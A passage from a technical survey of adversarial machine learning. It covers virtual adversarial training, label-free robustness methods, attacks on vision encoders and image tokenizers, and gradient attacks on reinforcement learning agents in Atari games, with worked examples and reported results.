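which is an L2 fast gradient step that uses the gradient a millionth of a unit away from x. VAT and the noisy start in TRADES are thus closer than their derivations suggest. TRADES simply takes more steps, under the L∞ norm.

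Each training update needs K + 2 backward passes: K to find the perturbation, one for the loss on labelled data and one for the KL term. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) found that an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1.37 times as long as in ordinary supervised training.

### How well virtual adversarial training works

Miyato and colleagues tested VAT with few labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives error rates on unattacked test images. "Random perturbation" is the same method with a random direction instead of r_v.

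| Labelled images and network | Random perturbation | VAT | VAT with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81% | 1.36% | – |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels, small network | 8.41% | 6.83% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels, small network | 18.56% | 14.87% | – |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels, large network | – | 5.77% | 4.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels, large network | – | 14.18% | 13.15% |

The entropy term rewards confident predictions. Adding it and randomly shifting and flipping the training images lowered the errors to 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10, which beat the best published semi-supervised results at the time. On MNIST with 100 labels, several methods based on generative models did better than VAT.

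The direction of the perturbation matters, since random perturbations of the same size did worse in every comparison. This could be partly because random directions make training noisier. To check this, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update on MNIST. This reduced the noise to about VAT's level at the start of training, but the random method still did worse.

VAT also performed well when every label was available. On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, its error rate was 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training with true-label L2 perturbations, 0.79% with L∞ perturbations and 1.11% with neither method. The differences are small, but ignoring the label when choosing the direction evidently did not hurt accuracy.

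The quadratic approximation is reliable only for small perturbations. In *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) see this as a limit on VAT, because it rules out larger, more damaging changes to the image. They instead perturb a generative model's internal code for the image and decode it into a new image, which can differ much more from the original.

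### Telling a direction from its opposite

If v is a dominant eigenvector of H, so is −v. Reversing r leaves rᵀHr unchanged, so the second-order approximation gives the same value for a step towards the decision boundary and the opposite step away from it. The sign of the power iteration result depends on which side the random vector d started on. For a two-class linear model, one round gives exactly w/‖w‖₂ or −w/‖w‖₂ with equal probability.

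Kim and colleagues resolved the ambiguity for logistic regression by including the third-order term. Let p be the probability of the predicted class. For small ε, the KL divergence of the step towards the boundary exceeds that of the opposite step by about

⅓ · p(1 − p)(2p − 1) · ε³‖w‖³

The predicted class has p above ½, so this is positive unless the input is exactly on the boundary. It is positive because the model's probabilities change faster near the boundary, where the logistic curve is steepest.

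Suppose the logit is 1, so p = 0.731, and the budget allows the logit to move by 0.5. The table compares the two possible steps in this case and in the three-class example, where the steps have length 0.4.

| Model and step | Second-order estimate | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, logit falls to 0.5 | 0.0246 | 0.0263 |
| Logistic, logit rises to 1.5 | 0.0246 | 0.0226 |
| Three classes, towards class 2 | 0.0360 | 0.0370 |
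| Three classes, opposite direction | 0.0360 | 0.0342 |

In both models, the step towards the boundary has the larger effect, by 8% to 16%. The third-order formula predicts a gap of 0.0038 for the logistic model, and the actual gap is 0.0037.

The sign of the step matters much more to an attacker than to someone training with VAT, because either step reveals almost the same sensitivity in the model's output. In the three-class example, one step changes the prediction, while the other raises the probability of class 1 from 0.592 to 0.713.

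To fix this, Kim and colleagues propose computing the divergence at both v and −v and keeping the larger. They also use points near the decision boundary as an extra "fake" class. With both changes, their method reached 95.9% accuracy on SVHN with 1,000 labels, against 93.2% for VAT, but on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels the two were nearly tied, at 85.3% and 85.1%. These figures don't separate the effect of checking both signs from that of the extra class.

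Even the direction with the larger divergence may not be the right one in a deep network. Kim and colleagues extend their result to networks made of linear pieces, but only in regions where following the gradient leads to the boundary. Elsewhere, small local fluctuations in the probabilities can make the best KL direction point away from the boundary. A hard pseudo-label determines the sign without a comparison, because a step along its gradient always lowers the predicted class's probability to first order.

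### Robust training with few labels

VAT's main purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Uesato and colleagues asked whether unlabelled images could also make a classifier robust to attack. They split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the additional error from predictions that change when the attack alters the input. Only the ordinary error requires labels, and it's the smaller part. An earlier adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87% accuracy on clean images but only 46% under attack.

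"Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?" tests two ways of using unlabelled images. With online targets, the target is the network's current output on the clean image, as in virtual adversarial training (VAT). With fixed targets, a classifier trained on the labelled images assigns pseudo-labels to the rest, and ordinary adversarial training then treats these as true labels. Combining both gave the best results.

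On CIFAR-10 they kept 4,000 labels, treated another 32,000 images as unlabelled, and tested with a 20-step attack at 8/255.

| Training data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled images only | 32.5% |
| 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images | 54.1% |
| All 36,000 images labelled | 55.5% |

The unlabelled images closed about 94% of the gap between the first row and the last. With only 1,000 labels, accuracy under attack was still 47.7%. Online targets alone beat a version of VAT adapted to the L∞ norm by 6.4 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to their use of ten PGD steps, where the VAT version used one FGSM step.

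Wrong pseudo-labels did surprisingly little damage. Even when the classifier that supplied them was wrong on 48% of images, the final network was 6.3 points more robust than the best one trained without unlabelled data. The paper's explanation is that a wrong but consistent target still teaches the network to give the same answer for an image and others close to it. The true label matters less for this than for learning what the image shows.

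Uesato and colleagues also added 200,000 images from web searches to the full CIFAR-10 training set, and got 56.3% accuracy under a stronger attack, compared with 52.6% for TRADES. Most of that gain came with a much deeper network, since accuracy was only 53.4% with the same architecture as TRADES. Using 500,000 web images reduced accuracy to 49.0%, probably because more of them showed things outside the ten classes. Selecting these images also depended on labels, because a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 ranked them.

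Robust self-training, a related method, also avoids the zero gradient. In the version that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines with TRADES, a separate, normally trained classifier provides the target for each unlabelled image. Its output usually differs from that of the model being trained, even on the clean image, so the gradient there isn't zero.

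TRADES remains a standard point of comparison, and *SORA* (2026) includes it with the same ten-step KL attack. Other recent work trains without attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) combines a self-supervised objective, which trains the model by prediction instead of from labels, with a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. The resulting models reached 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, whose results aren't directly comparable with those from the standard version.

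### Attacking models that have no classes

Many image systems now build on a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features or an embedding. Separate, smaller models then use these features to classify images, outline objects or write captions. The encoder doesn't predict classes, so an attacker can't use its top class as a pseudo-label, but can still compare its output for the altered image with its output for the original.

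In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues look for the perturbation that minimizes the cosine similarity between an image's original and perturbed features. In one example on the encoder DINOv2, a single perturbed image fooled both a classifier and a model that outlines objects. An attack designed for one of those tasks worked best on that task but transferred poorly to the other. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) develops another task-independent attack for encoders built on attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of an image.

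The gradient is again zero at the original image, because the similarity is at its maximum there. The algorithm printed by Pulfer and colleagues starts from that image, so if followed literally, it would never change the image. Their attack does work, so presumably the code adds some noise or rounding errors get it started.

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) also uses power iteration, here to find the direction in which a network's output changes fastest when that output is a single score for how real an image looks. The absolute change in the score has a sharp corner at zero instead of a flat minimum, but the attack still needs a small random displacement to get a direction.

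*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) tests how much weaker an attack is without labels. A discrete tokenizer converts an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, which a language model can process like words. The label-free attack maximizes the squared distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings just before the tokenizer rounds them to codes. Against three classifiers built on tokenizers, it usually did nearly as well as an attack on the whole classifier with the true labels, but it fell behind when only small perturbations were allowed.

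An attacker can make the same attack targeted by replacing the label with a second image that fits the desired caption. The attack moves the first image's embeddings towards those of the second, and the language model then produces that caption. The two images have different embeddings, so this version has a usable gradient from the start.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used the untargeted attack for training. They fine-tuned each tokenizer on ImageNet photographs, without using labels, so that its embeddings of attacked images stayed close to the original tokenizer's embeddings of the clean ones. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier built on UniTok, one of these tokenizers. Imagenette is an easier, ten-class subset of ImageNet.

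| Budget in fine-tuning | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked at 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.2% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 99.2% | 75.0% | 66.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 97.8% | 82.7% | 58.3% | 23.6% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 42.3% | 23.6% |

On Imagenette, a classifier that had failed on every attacked image got more than four in five right, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 1.4 points. On ImageNet, accuracy on attacked images rose much less and accuracy on clean images fell much more. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes this trade-off as general and reports that no earlier defence had made encoders more robust without making them generalize less well.

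## Why sequential decision tasks supply no labels

A photograph of a cat has a correct label even if no one has written it down, but a video game frame doesn't come with a correct move, and finding one can mean working out how the rest of the game would go. Programs that play games or control machines often learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program, called the agent, tries actions and receives numerical rewards. These rewards measure how well the agent is doing, but they can't be used as the label y in the fast gradient formula.

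### Agents, rewards and returns

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent landing a spaceship. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the ship's position, angle and angular velocity, and of whether its legs touch the ground. It then chooses one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left thruster, fire the right thruster or do nothing. The simulator moves the ship to a new state and gives the agent a reward.

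The state is the full situation, and the observation is the part the agent receives. The attacks in this and the following sections change only the observation. For example, an attack doesn't change the ship's altitude, but it makes the agent act on a false reading.

The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. Training aims to maximize the expected return, the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

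G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the Bellman equation that links successive Q-values:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ·Q(s′, a′) ]

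where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there.

Three kinds of agent matter for the attacks:

- A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs an estimated Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQNs to play seven Atari games from screen images, with between 4 and 18 actions to choose from.
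- A policy-gradient method trains a network that outputs the action probabilities directly, and makes an action more likely if high returns followed it. TRPO is an example.
- An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic, which estimates values and so helps to judge the actor's choices. A3C is an example, and programmers usually implement the popular method PPO this way too.

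To an attacker, a policy network with a fixed list of actions looks like a classifier. It turns pixels into one score per action, and the same cross-entropy gradient formula applies, but the task doesn't supply the ground-truth label y that the formula uses.

### A reward is not a label

An agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and can move left or right. Reaching cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The record of one episode below includes the return from each step for γ = 0.9.

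| Step | Cell | Action | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right | 0 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 2 | left | 0 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1 | right | 0 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 2 | right | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 3 | right | 1 | 1 |

The agent's record lists the cells it visited, the actions it took and its rewards, which are all 0 until the last move. It doesn't give the correct action for any step. Anyone who knows the corridor can see that step 2 was a mistake, but the agent received the same reward of 0 for it as for the good moves around it.

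Using the return instead of the reward deals with the delay but creates another problem. The mistake at step 2 has a higher return (0.729) than the correct move at step 1 (0.656), because the later mistake also lowers the return from step 1. If the agent had gone right every time, the return from step 1 would have been 0.81. A return therefore reflects both an action and everything the agent did later. Mnih and colleagues point out that in Atari games, feedback on an action may come only after thousands of time steps.

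Even if a reward were immediate and depended only on the action just taken, it would give the attacker less information than a label, which identifies the correct choice among all possible actions. The reward scores only the action the agent took, so if that action earns 5 points, the attacker still doesn't know whether another would have earned 3 or 8.

The corridor agent happened to return to cell 2 and try the other direction, so comparing steps 2 and 4 suggests that right is better there. Agents learn in roughly this way, but the result is an estimate from repeated attempts, and an agent that plays from images rarely sees exactly the same screen twice.

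Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning data is "inherently unlabeled", so someone attacking a trained agent lacks the label y that the fast gradient method requires. Gross and colleagues identify the missing label more precisely as the optimal distribution over actions for each observation.

The attacker can't make up for the missing labels by differentiating the reward. The reward depends on the true state and the action, and a tiny change to the observation affects neither unless it changes which action the agent chooses. For an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, the gradient of the reward with respect to the observation is therefore zero almost everywhere.

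Rewards are useful for scoring an attack afterwards, though. Measuring the damage to an agent only requires comparing its total reward with and without the attack, whereas counting a classifier's errors requires true labels.

### When several actions are equally good

If the corridor has a reward at both ends and the agent starts in the middle, left and right are equally good, so the correct answer is a set of two actions. A one-hot label for "left" would wrongly treat "right" as an error. Splitting the label evenly doesn't work either, because cross-entropy would then heavily penalize an agent that always goes left, even though that agent loses no reward.

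An attack can change an agent's action without doing harm. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues allow for this in the defence for DQNs they present in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020). They calculate bounds on each action's Q-value under any perturbation within the budget, then penalize overlap between the range for the action taken and the ranges for the others. They weight each overlap by how much worse the other action is, so overlap between two equally good actions adds no penalty.

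### Why not raise the agent's training loss?

FGSM attacks a classifier by raising the loss it was trained to minimize. Agents also have training losses, which need no external labels, so an attacker might try raising those instead.

A DQN trains on the squared temporal-difference (TD) error:

L = ( r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The part before the minus sign is the target. It combines one observed reward with the network's own estimate of everything that follows. The target therefore depends on the network's weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning, as Mnih and colleagues point out, are fixed before training begins. The loss measures how well two successive estimates agree, which is a different matter from whether a was the best action.

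The attacker also has to alter the observation before the agent acts, when neither the reward r nor the next state s′ exists yet. The attacker would therefore have to predict both.

Suppose the attacker can do so, and holds the target fixed. The gradient is then

∇_s L = −2·(target − Q(s, a))·∇_s Q(s, a)

If the network's estimate is below the target, raising the loss lowers Q(s, a), which may make the agent switch actions. If the estimate is above the target, raising the loss raises Q(s, a) further and can make the agent favour action a even more. If the estimate equals the target, the gradient is zero.

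In the original corridor, the optimal Q-values in cell 2 are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, and the target for right is also 0.9. The table compares two ways a perturbation might change the network's estimates.

| Effect of the perturbation | Q for right | Q for left | TD loss for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0 | Right |
| Both estimates rise by 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.229 | 0.25 | Right |
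| Right falls by 0.1, left rises by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.829 | 0.01 | Left |

The perturbation that raises the TD loss 25 times as much does no harm, while the other sends the agent the wrong way. Cross-entropy on a classifier doesn't have this weakness because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the softmax output unchanged, whereas the TD loss depends on one action's score without comparing it to the others.

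The TD error doesn't reliably measure how wrong the Q-values are. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied the Bellman error, which is the average TD error for a given state and action. They show that with γ = 0.99, two sets of Q-values can both have an average absolute Bellman error of 1 while one set is wrong by 1 everywhere and the other by 100. An error shared by all the Q-values mostly cancels between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Their paper is about estimating values, not about attacks, but the example applies to attacks too, because the set that is wrong by 100 has the same constant added to every Q-value and so still ranks the actions correctly.

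Policy-gradient losses look more promising. In OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of an online course, the loss for one step is

L = −w·ln π(a | s)

where a is the action taken and w is the return of the episode. This is the cross-entropy loss with the agent's action as the label, multiplied by w. FGSM ignores the size of w but not its sign.

In the corridor episode, the undiscounted return is 1, so w = 1 at every step, including the mistake at step 2. Raising the loss there makes "left" less likely, which helps the agent. If each move instead had a reward of −1 and reaching the exit added nothing, the shortest route would still be best, but every w would be negative, and raising the loss would make the agent more likely to repeat the actions it took. The direction of the attack would therefore depend on how the designer set up the rewards.

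Many algorithms avoid this by replacing w with the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive for actions that are better than the policy's average. Raising the loss then makes good actions less likely and bad ones more likely, which is what an attacker wants. But the attacker now needs estimates of Q and V, and might as well use a critic directly as the attack objective. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, V(s) equals the Q-value of that action, so its advantage is zero. Any nonzero weight then comes from estimation error, and FGSM would turn it into a full-sized step in a direction that may be wrong.

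OpenAI warns that this "loss" doesn't measure performance, even during training. Its gradient with respect to the weights can be used to improve performance only at the current weights and with data from the current policy. After the first update this no longer holds, and reducing the loss further on the same data usually ruins the policy. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker's gradient, which is taken with respect to the observation rather than the weights.

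Actor-critic losses include further terms. The A3C loss, as Oikarinen and colleagues write it, adds the squared error of the value estimate and subtracts a multiple of the policy's entropy. An attacker raising this loss could use the perturbation to worsen the value estimate, which the agent doesn't use when choosing actions, or to lower the entropy, which makes the policy more certain of its choice.

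Robust training can use training losses because the code has already recorded r and s′. Oikarinen and colleagues tried minimizing an upper bound on the training loss under attack. For DQN and A3C, penalizing overlap between actions worked better, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) adopts the overlap method for that reason. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues used the loss bound, since the overlap method doesn't work when actions are continuous quantities such as forces. These results are only indirect evidence about attacks, but they fit the corridor example, where the ranking of the actions is what matters.

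Attackers can also minimize the TD loss rather than maximize it. In the Robust Sarsa attack from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), they do this to train a critic.

### Demonstrations and solved games

Some sequential tasks do have labelled actions. In imitation learning, an expert performs the task, and the training code treats each of the expert's actions as the label for the observation at that moment. Many robot models that take camera images and a written instruction learn this way, from recordings of people operating the robot. This is ordinary supervised learning, so an attacker with a copy of the recordings can run the fast gradient method on them as on MNIST.

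At run time the robot sees new images for which nobody has recorded an expert's action. The attacker could ask an expert, but the answer would have to arrive before the robot moves. The demonstrations aren't quite ground truth either. If a person steered a robot arm to the left of a cup, the recording doesn't show that going to the right would have been just as good.

Labels of this kind can also come from the agent under attack. Inkawhich and colleagues consider an attacker who intercepts the agent's observations and actions but not its rewards. The attacker trains an "imitator" to predict the agent's next action, using the observed actions as labels. These labels accurately describe the agent's behavior, but the agent may not have chosen the right actions.

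Solved games are a stronger counterexample. A program can compute the result of every Connect Four position under perfect play, and the whole board is visible, so an attacker could look up a best move at run time and use it as y. If several moves are equally good, the attacker has to pick one or use them all. "Inherently unlabeled" is therefore a little too strong, because a solver can add labels for some tasks even though the agent's experience contains none.

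A trained Connect Four agent can also fall far short of a solver. Gross and colleagues trained agents for both players and tested them with player 1's first coin in each of the seven columns. When player 1 opened in the centre column, player 2 won every time, although player 1 wins from there with perfect play. Only the results for the two edge columns match the game's known solution.

For most tasks, no such solution exists. A planner could search ahead in a copy of the simulator, but with 18 actions to choose from at each step, there are about 3.6 trillion possible sequences of ten actions. The planner would also need the true state, which the screen may show only in part. Mnih and colleagues note that many different internal states of an Atari game look the same on a single screen.

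Software testers call the lack of a known correct output the oracle problem. For the spaceship, Gross and colleagues suggest checking whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. That check evaluates the whole landing but doesn't show which thruster the agent should have fired at any one moment. An attacker who needs a label y for that moment usually has to take it from the agent's own output, as Huang and colleagues did.

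## Attacking a policy with its own chosen action as the label

The obvious substitute for a missing label is the action the policy would have taken anyway. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well, so that the action it ranks first is the right one, and used that action as a one-hot label. The loss is the usual cross-entropy,

J = −ln π(a* | s)

where a* is the policy's top-ranked action for the unaltered observation s. FGSM then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that makes a* less likely.

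This attack applies the predicted-class attack on images to actions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It assumes that the policy's chosen action is right, which is harder to check than whether an image's predicted class is right. With images, an attacker can usually compare the predicted class with a recorded label and leave out the images where the two differ. Nobody has recorded the right action for each frame of Pong, so the attacker can't leave out the frames where the policy is wrong.

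### Why a deep Q-network needs a softmax

The attack runs as described on policies trained with TRPO or A3C, because those networks output probabilities. A DQN outputs Q-values, and its policy takes the action with the highest one. As a distribution, this policy gives that action probability 1 and every other action 0. The label is the same distribution, so the loss is −ln 1, which is zero. A tiny change to the image almost always leaves the same action with the highest Q-value, so the loss stays at zero and its gradient is zero. The loss jumps only where two actions tie for the highest Q-value.

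Huang and colleagues got around this by putting the Q-values through a softmax, as if they were logits:

p_a = exp(Q_a / T) / Σ_b exp(Q_b / T)

T is the temperature, which they set to 1. The gradient formula for logits then applies to the Q-values with an extra factor of 1/T, so a step along the gradient pushes the chosen action's Q-value down and the others up. They used the softmax only to build the perturbation, and during play the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value.

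With two actions, the temperature changes only the length of the gradient, which doesn't affect FGSM. With three or more, it also changes how the attack divides its upward push among the actions the policy didn't choose. Suppose the Q-values are 3, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Share of the upward push on action 2 | Share on action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |

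A low temperature concentrates the attack on the runner-up, which is usually the easiest action to bring to the top.

Q-values are in units of reward, so scaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the temperature. Multiplying every reward by 10 would make the Q-values 30, 20 and 0. The best action would be the same, but an attacker using a temperature of 1 would now get the division in the table's first row. Two DQNs that play identically can therefore receive different perturbations. This matters less for Atari, because Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training.

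### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with DQN, TRPO and A3C, all using the same network architecture. The network took the last four screens as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to brightness values between 0 and 1.

For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three, each scoring within 80% of the best in the last ten training iterations. This makes the pseudo-label more trustworthy because it removes the policies most likely to choose badly. Each reported result is the average undiscounted return over ten rollouts (runs of the game under attack).

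In many cases, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. An ε of this size is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, too small for people to see. Converting the altered screens to 8-bit images would erase the change, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers at a later stage, just before they reach the network.

Policies trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable. DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable, especially to the L∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This is a little surprising, because an attack on a DQN has no effect unless it changes the top-ranked action. TRPO and A3C policies sample their actions from a probability distribution, so even a small shift in the probabilities can change how they play. The softmax substitute used for DQN evidently gave a good enough direction for the attack.

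At the same ε, the L1 attack did the most damage, as the linear approximation predicts for matched budgets. The network has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 inputs, so at ε = 0.001 the total L1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels fully white. In one Pong example, the L1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person watching the screen could notice the fake ball, so the L1 attack suits an attacker who doesn't need to stay hidden.

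Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on one policy and used them against another. In one test, the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and network architecture but not its weights, so it used a policy trained the same way from a different random start. In a harder test, the attacker didn't know the algorithm either and used a policy trained with a different one. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm still reduced the return substantially in most games, particularly at larger ε. L1 perturbations transferred best, and for most combinations of game and algorithm they did nearly as much damage as perturbations computed on the target itself.

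### Random noise and the timing of attacks

Any disturbance might confuse an agent that has only seen clean screens, so a fall in the return doesn't by itself prove that the gradient's direction mattered. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested whether it did on an A3C agent playing Pong. They worked independently of Huang and colleagues at about the same time, and also set y to a one-hot label for the policy's top action.

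The random noise added between 0 and β to each pixel. With β up to 0.02, the agent played almost as well as before, but at 0.05 and above it played much worse. FGSM succeeded with much smaller changes, and most of the later tests used ε = 0.001. The frames had 42 × 42 pixels, so by the earlier calculation for a linear score, FGSM would have √1,764, or 42, times the effect of random changes of the same size. The measured gap roughly matches this.

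An agent acts thousands of times in a game, so the attacker can also choose when to attack, a choice that doesn't arise with single images. Kos and Song compared several schedules at ε = 0.001.

- Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect.
- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame, and reusing it on the nine frames in between, worked as well as computing one for every frame.
- Perturbing only the frames where the agent's value estimate exceeded 1.4 was very effective, although it altered only a fraction of the frames.

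Reused perturbations are based on the label from an earlier frame, and the policy's preferred action may well change within ten frames. The attack was still just as effective, so it can't depend closely on having the right pseudo-label in every frame.

An attacker can also time perturbations using the value estimate from A3C's critic, since the agent is most worth disrupting when it is about to earn a reward. On average this schedule perturbed 120 frames per game, while perturbing every tenth frame affected 125 and did far less harm. The number of attacks was almost the same, so the gain came from their timing. The value estimate only determines when to attack, and the label in the loss is still the policy's own action.

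Kos and Song also retrained the agent with random noise or FGSM perturbations on every frame. It then withstood some FGSM attacks, including some with larger perturbations than those used in retraining. They next mapped the actions the policy chose around a single frame, along the FGSM direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. The map was a patchwork of different actions before retraining and seemed even more fragmented afterwards. The agent's resistance to FGSM therefore may not extend to stronger attacks, as Kos and Song warn.

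### Attacks by eavesdropping

An attacker who transfers a perturbation from another policy still needs a copy of the game to train that policy. Inkawhich and colleagues considered an attacker who has no such copy. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which runs the agent and sends back actions. The attacker can alter the images in transit and may be able to observe the actions or rewards, but can't run the environment.

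Such an attacker can train a proxy, a network that learns a related task from the intercepted data, and compute the perturbation on that. Inkawhich and colleagues tried three proxies and used each one's own output as y, because the true value isn't available at the time of the attack. The attacker doesn't yet know the next frame, the eventual return or even the action the agent is about to take.

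| Proxy | What the attacker intercepts | What it predicts | What fills y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychic | Frames | The next frame | The predicted frame plus a small constant |
| Assessor | Frames and rewards | The return | The predicted return plus a small constant |
| Imitator | Frames and actions | The agent's action | The top-ranked action, as a one-hot label |

The imitator is a classifier, so a one-hot label gives it a nonzero gradient, as it does for an image classifier. The other two proxies predict quantities, and their own output is a perfect match for itself. Let f(x) be the assessor's predicted return, and take the squared error (f(x′) − y)² as the loss. Its gradient at the original frame is

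2(f(x) − y) ∇_x f(x)

With y = f(x) this is zero. With y = f(x) + c, it becomes −2c ∇_x f(x), which gives the attacker a direction. (Inkawhich and colleagues trained the assessor with the Huber loss, which is proportional to the squared error when the error is small.)

FGSM discards the size of the gradient, so the sign of c matters but its size doesn't, as long as it is small. The constant both avoids a zero gradient and sets the attacker's goal. A positive c makes the attack lower the predicted return, so the assessor rates the position on the screen as worse than it is. A negative c would make the attack raise the predicted return.

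If the attacker adds the same positive constant to every pixel of the psychic's predicted next frame, raising the squared error means darkening the whole predicted frame, which has no obvious connection with the agent's choice of action. The attack can still do harm if the psychic and the agent rely on the same parts of the screen. On Pong, the psychic's perturbations did concentrate around the ball and paddles, though less sharply than those of the other proxies.

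The experiments used DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Small random noise badly hurt the performance of agents trained on clean screens, so Inkawhich and colleagues trained their agents with noise before attacking them. This makes it more likely that any remaining damage comes from the direction of the perturbation. For comparison, they also attacked using a surrogate agent trained in the real game, as Huang and colleagues had done.

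The imitator did about as well as the surrogate in all four games, even though its attacker had never played any of them. The assessor generally needed a larger ε to do the same damage. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the assessor is a less accurate model because returns are hard to predict from rare and variable rewards. Another possible reason comes from saliency maps for Seaquest, which show the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The assessor's output depended less on the agent's own submarine and more on the objects around it.

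The psychic generally did worse than the imitator, except in Breakout, where the two were about equal. In Breakout, the current frame and the agent's action determine the next frame, so a network that predicts the next frame well has to learn what the agent will do. In the other games, much of the movement on the screen is unrelated to the agent.

The momentum attack was not much better than the one-step attack here, although it had transferred well between image classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues think the extra steps tailor the perturbation to the proxy's loss, which differs from the agent's.

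They also tried to time their attacks without access to the agent's value estimates. One network predicted the next frame for every possible action, and the assessor estimated the return from each. The attacker perturbed the current frame only if these estimates differed enough. This is arguably a better criterion than a high value, because a position can have a high value whatever the agent does next. The method clearly outperformed attacking at random moments but did worse than timing based on a surrogate agent.

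### When the policy's choice is wrong

Suppose the true Q-values of two actions are 2 and 10, and the policy picks the first. The attacker takes the first action as the label and lowers its probability. If this makes the agent switch to the second action, its expected return rises by 8. The loss still goes up as intended, so the attacker can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

The effect on the average return depends on how often the policy is right. Imagine that every state offers two actions whose Q-values differ by 8, and that the attacker strikes at one randomly chosen step and always succeeds. If the policy picks the better action in a share q of the states, the average change in return is

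8(1 − q) − 8q = 8 − 16q

Under this attack, a policy that is right 90% of the time loses 6.4 on average. A policy that is right half the time loses nothing, and one that is right less often than that gains. Attacks on every step are more complicated, because the Q-values are calculated as if the policy plays normally afterwards.

Gross and colleagues say the method assumes that the policy is optimal. This assumption is stronger than the attacker needs when there are many actions. A policy that always picks the second-best of 18 actions is still a good target, since most of the alternatives are worse. Even when the policy is optimal, changing its action may do no harm. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects: move up, move down and stay put. An attack that replaces one "up" action with the other has no effect on the game.

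Gross and colleagues applied FGSM to an agent for Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They mapped the positions and speeds at which the attack changed the agent's action. Most were near the start or where the car was building up momentum on its way out. Finding out whether a given change hurts the agent's performance would require a separate comparison of the returns.

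#### Weak agents that hardly react

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, found that the attack depended on how well the agent had learned. Their agents commanded simulated troops in two custom scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. In TigerClaw, the troops cross a dry riverbed and attack, and in the other scenario they defend a base.

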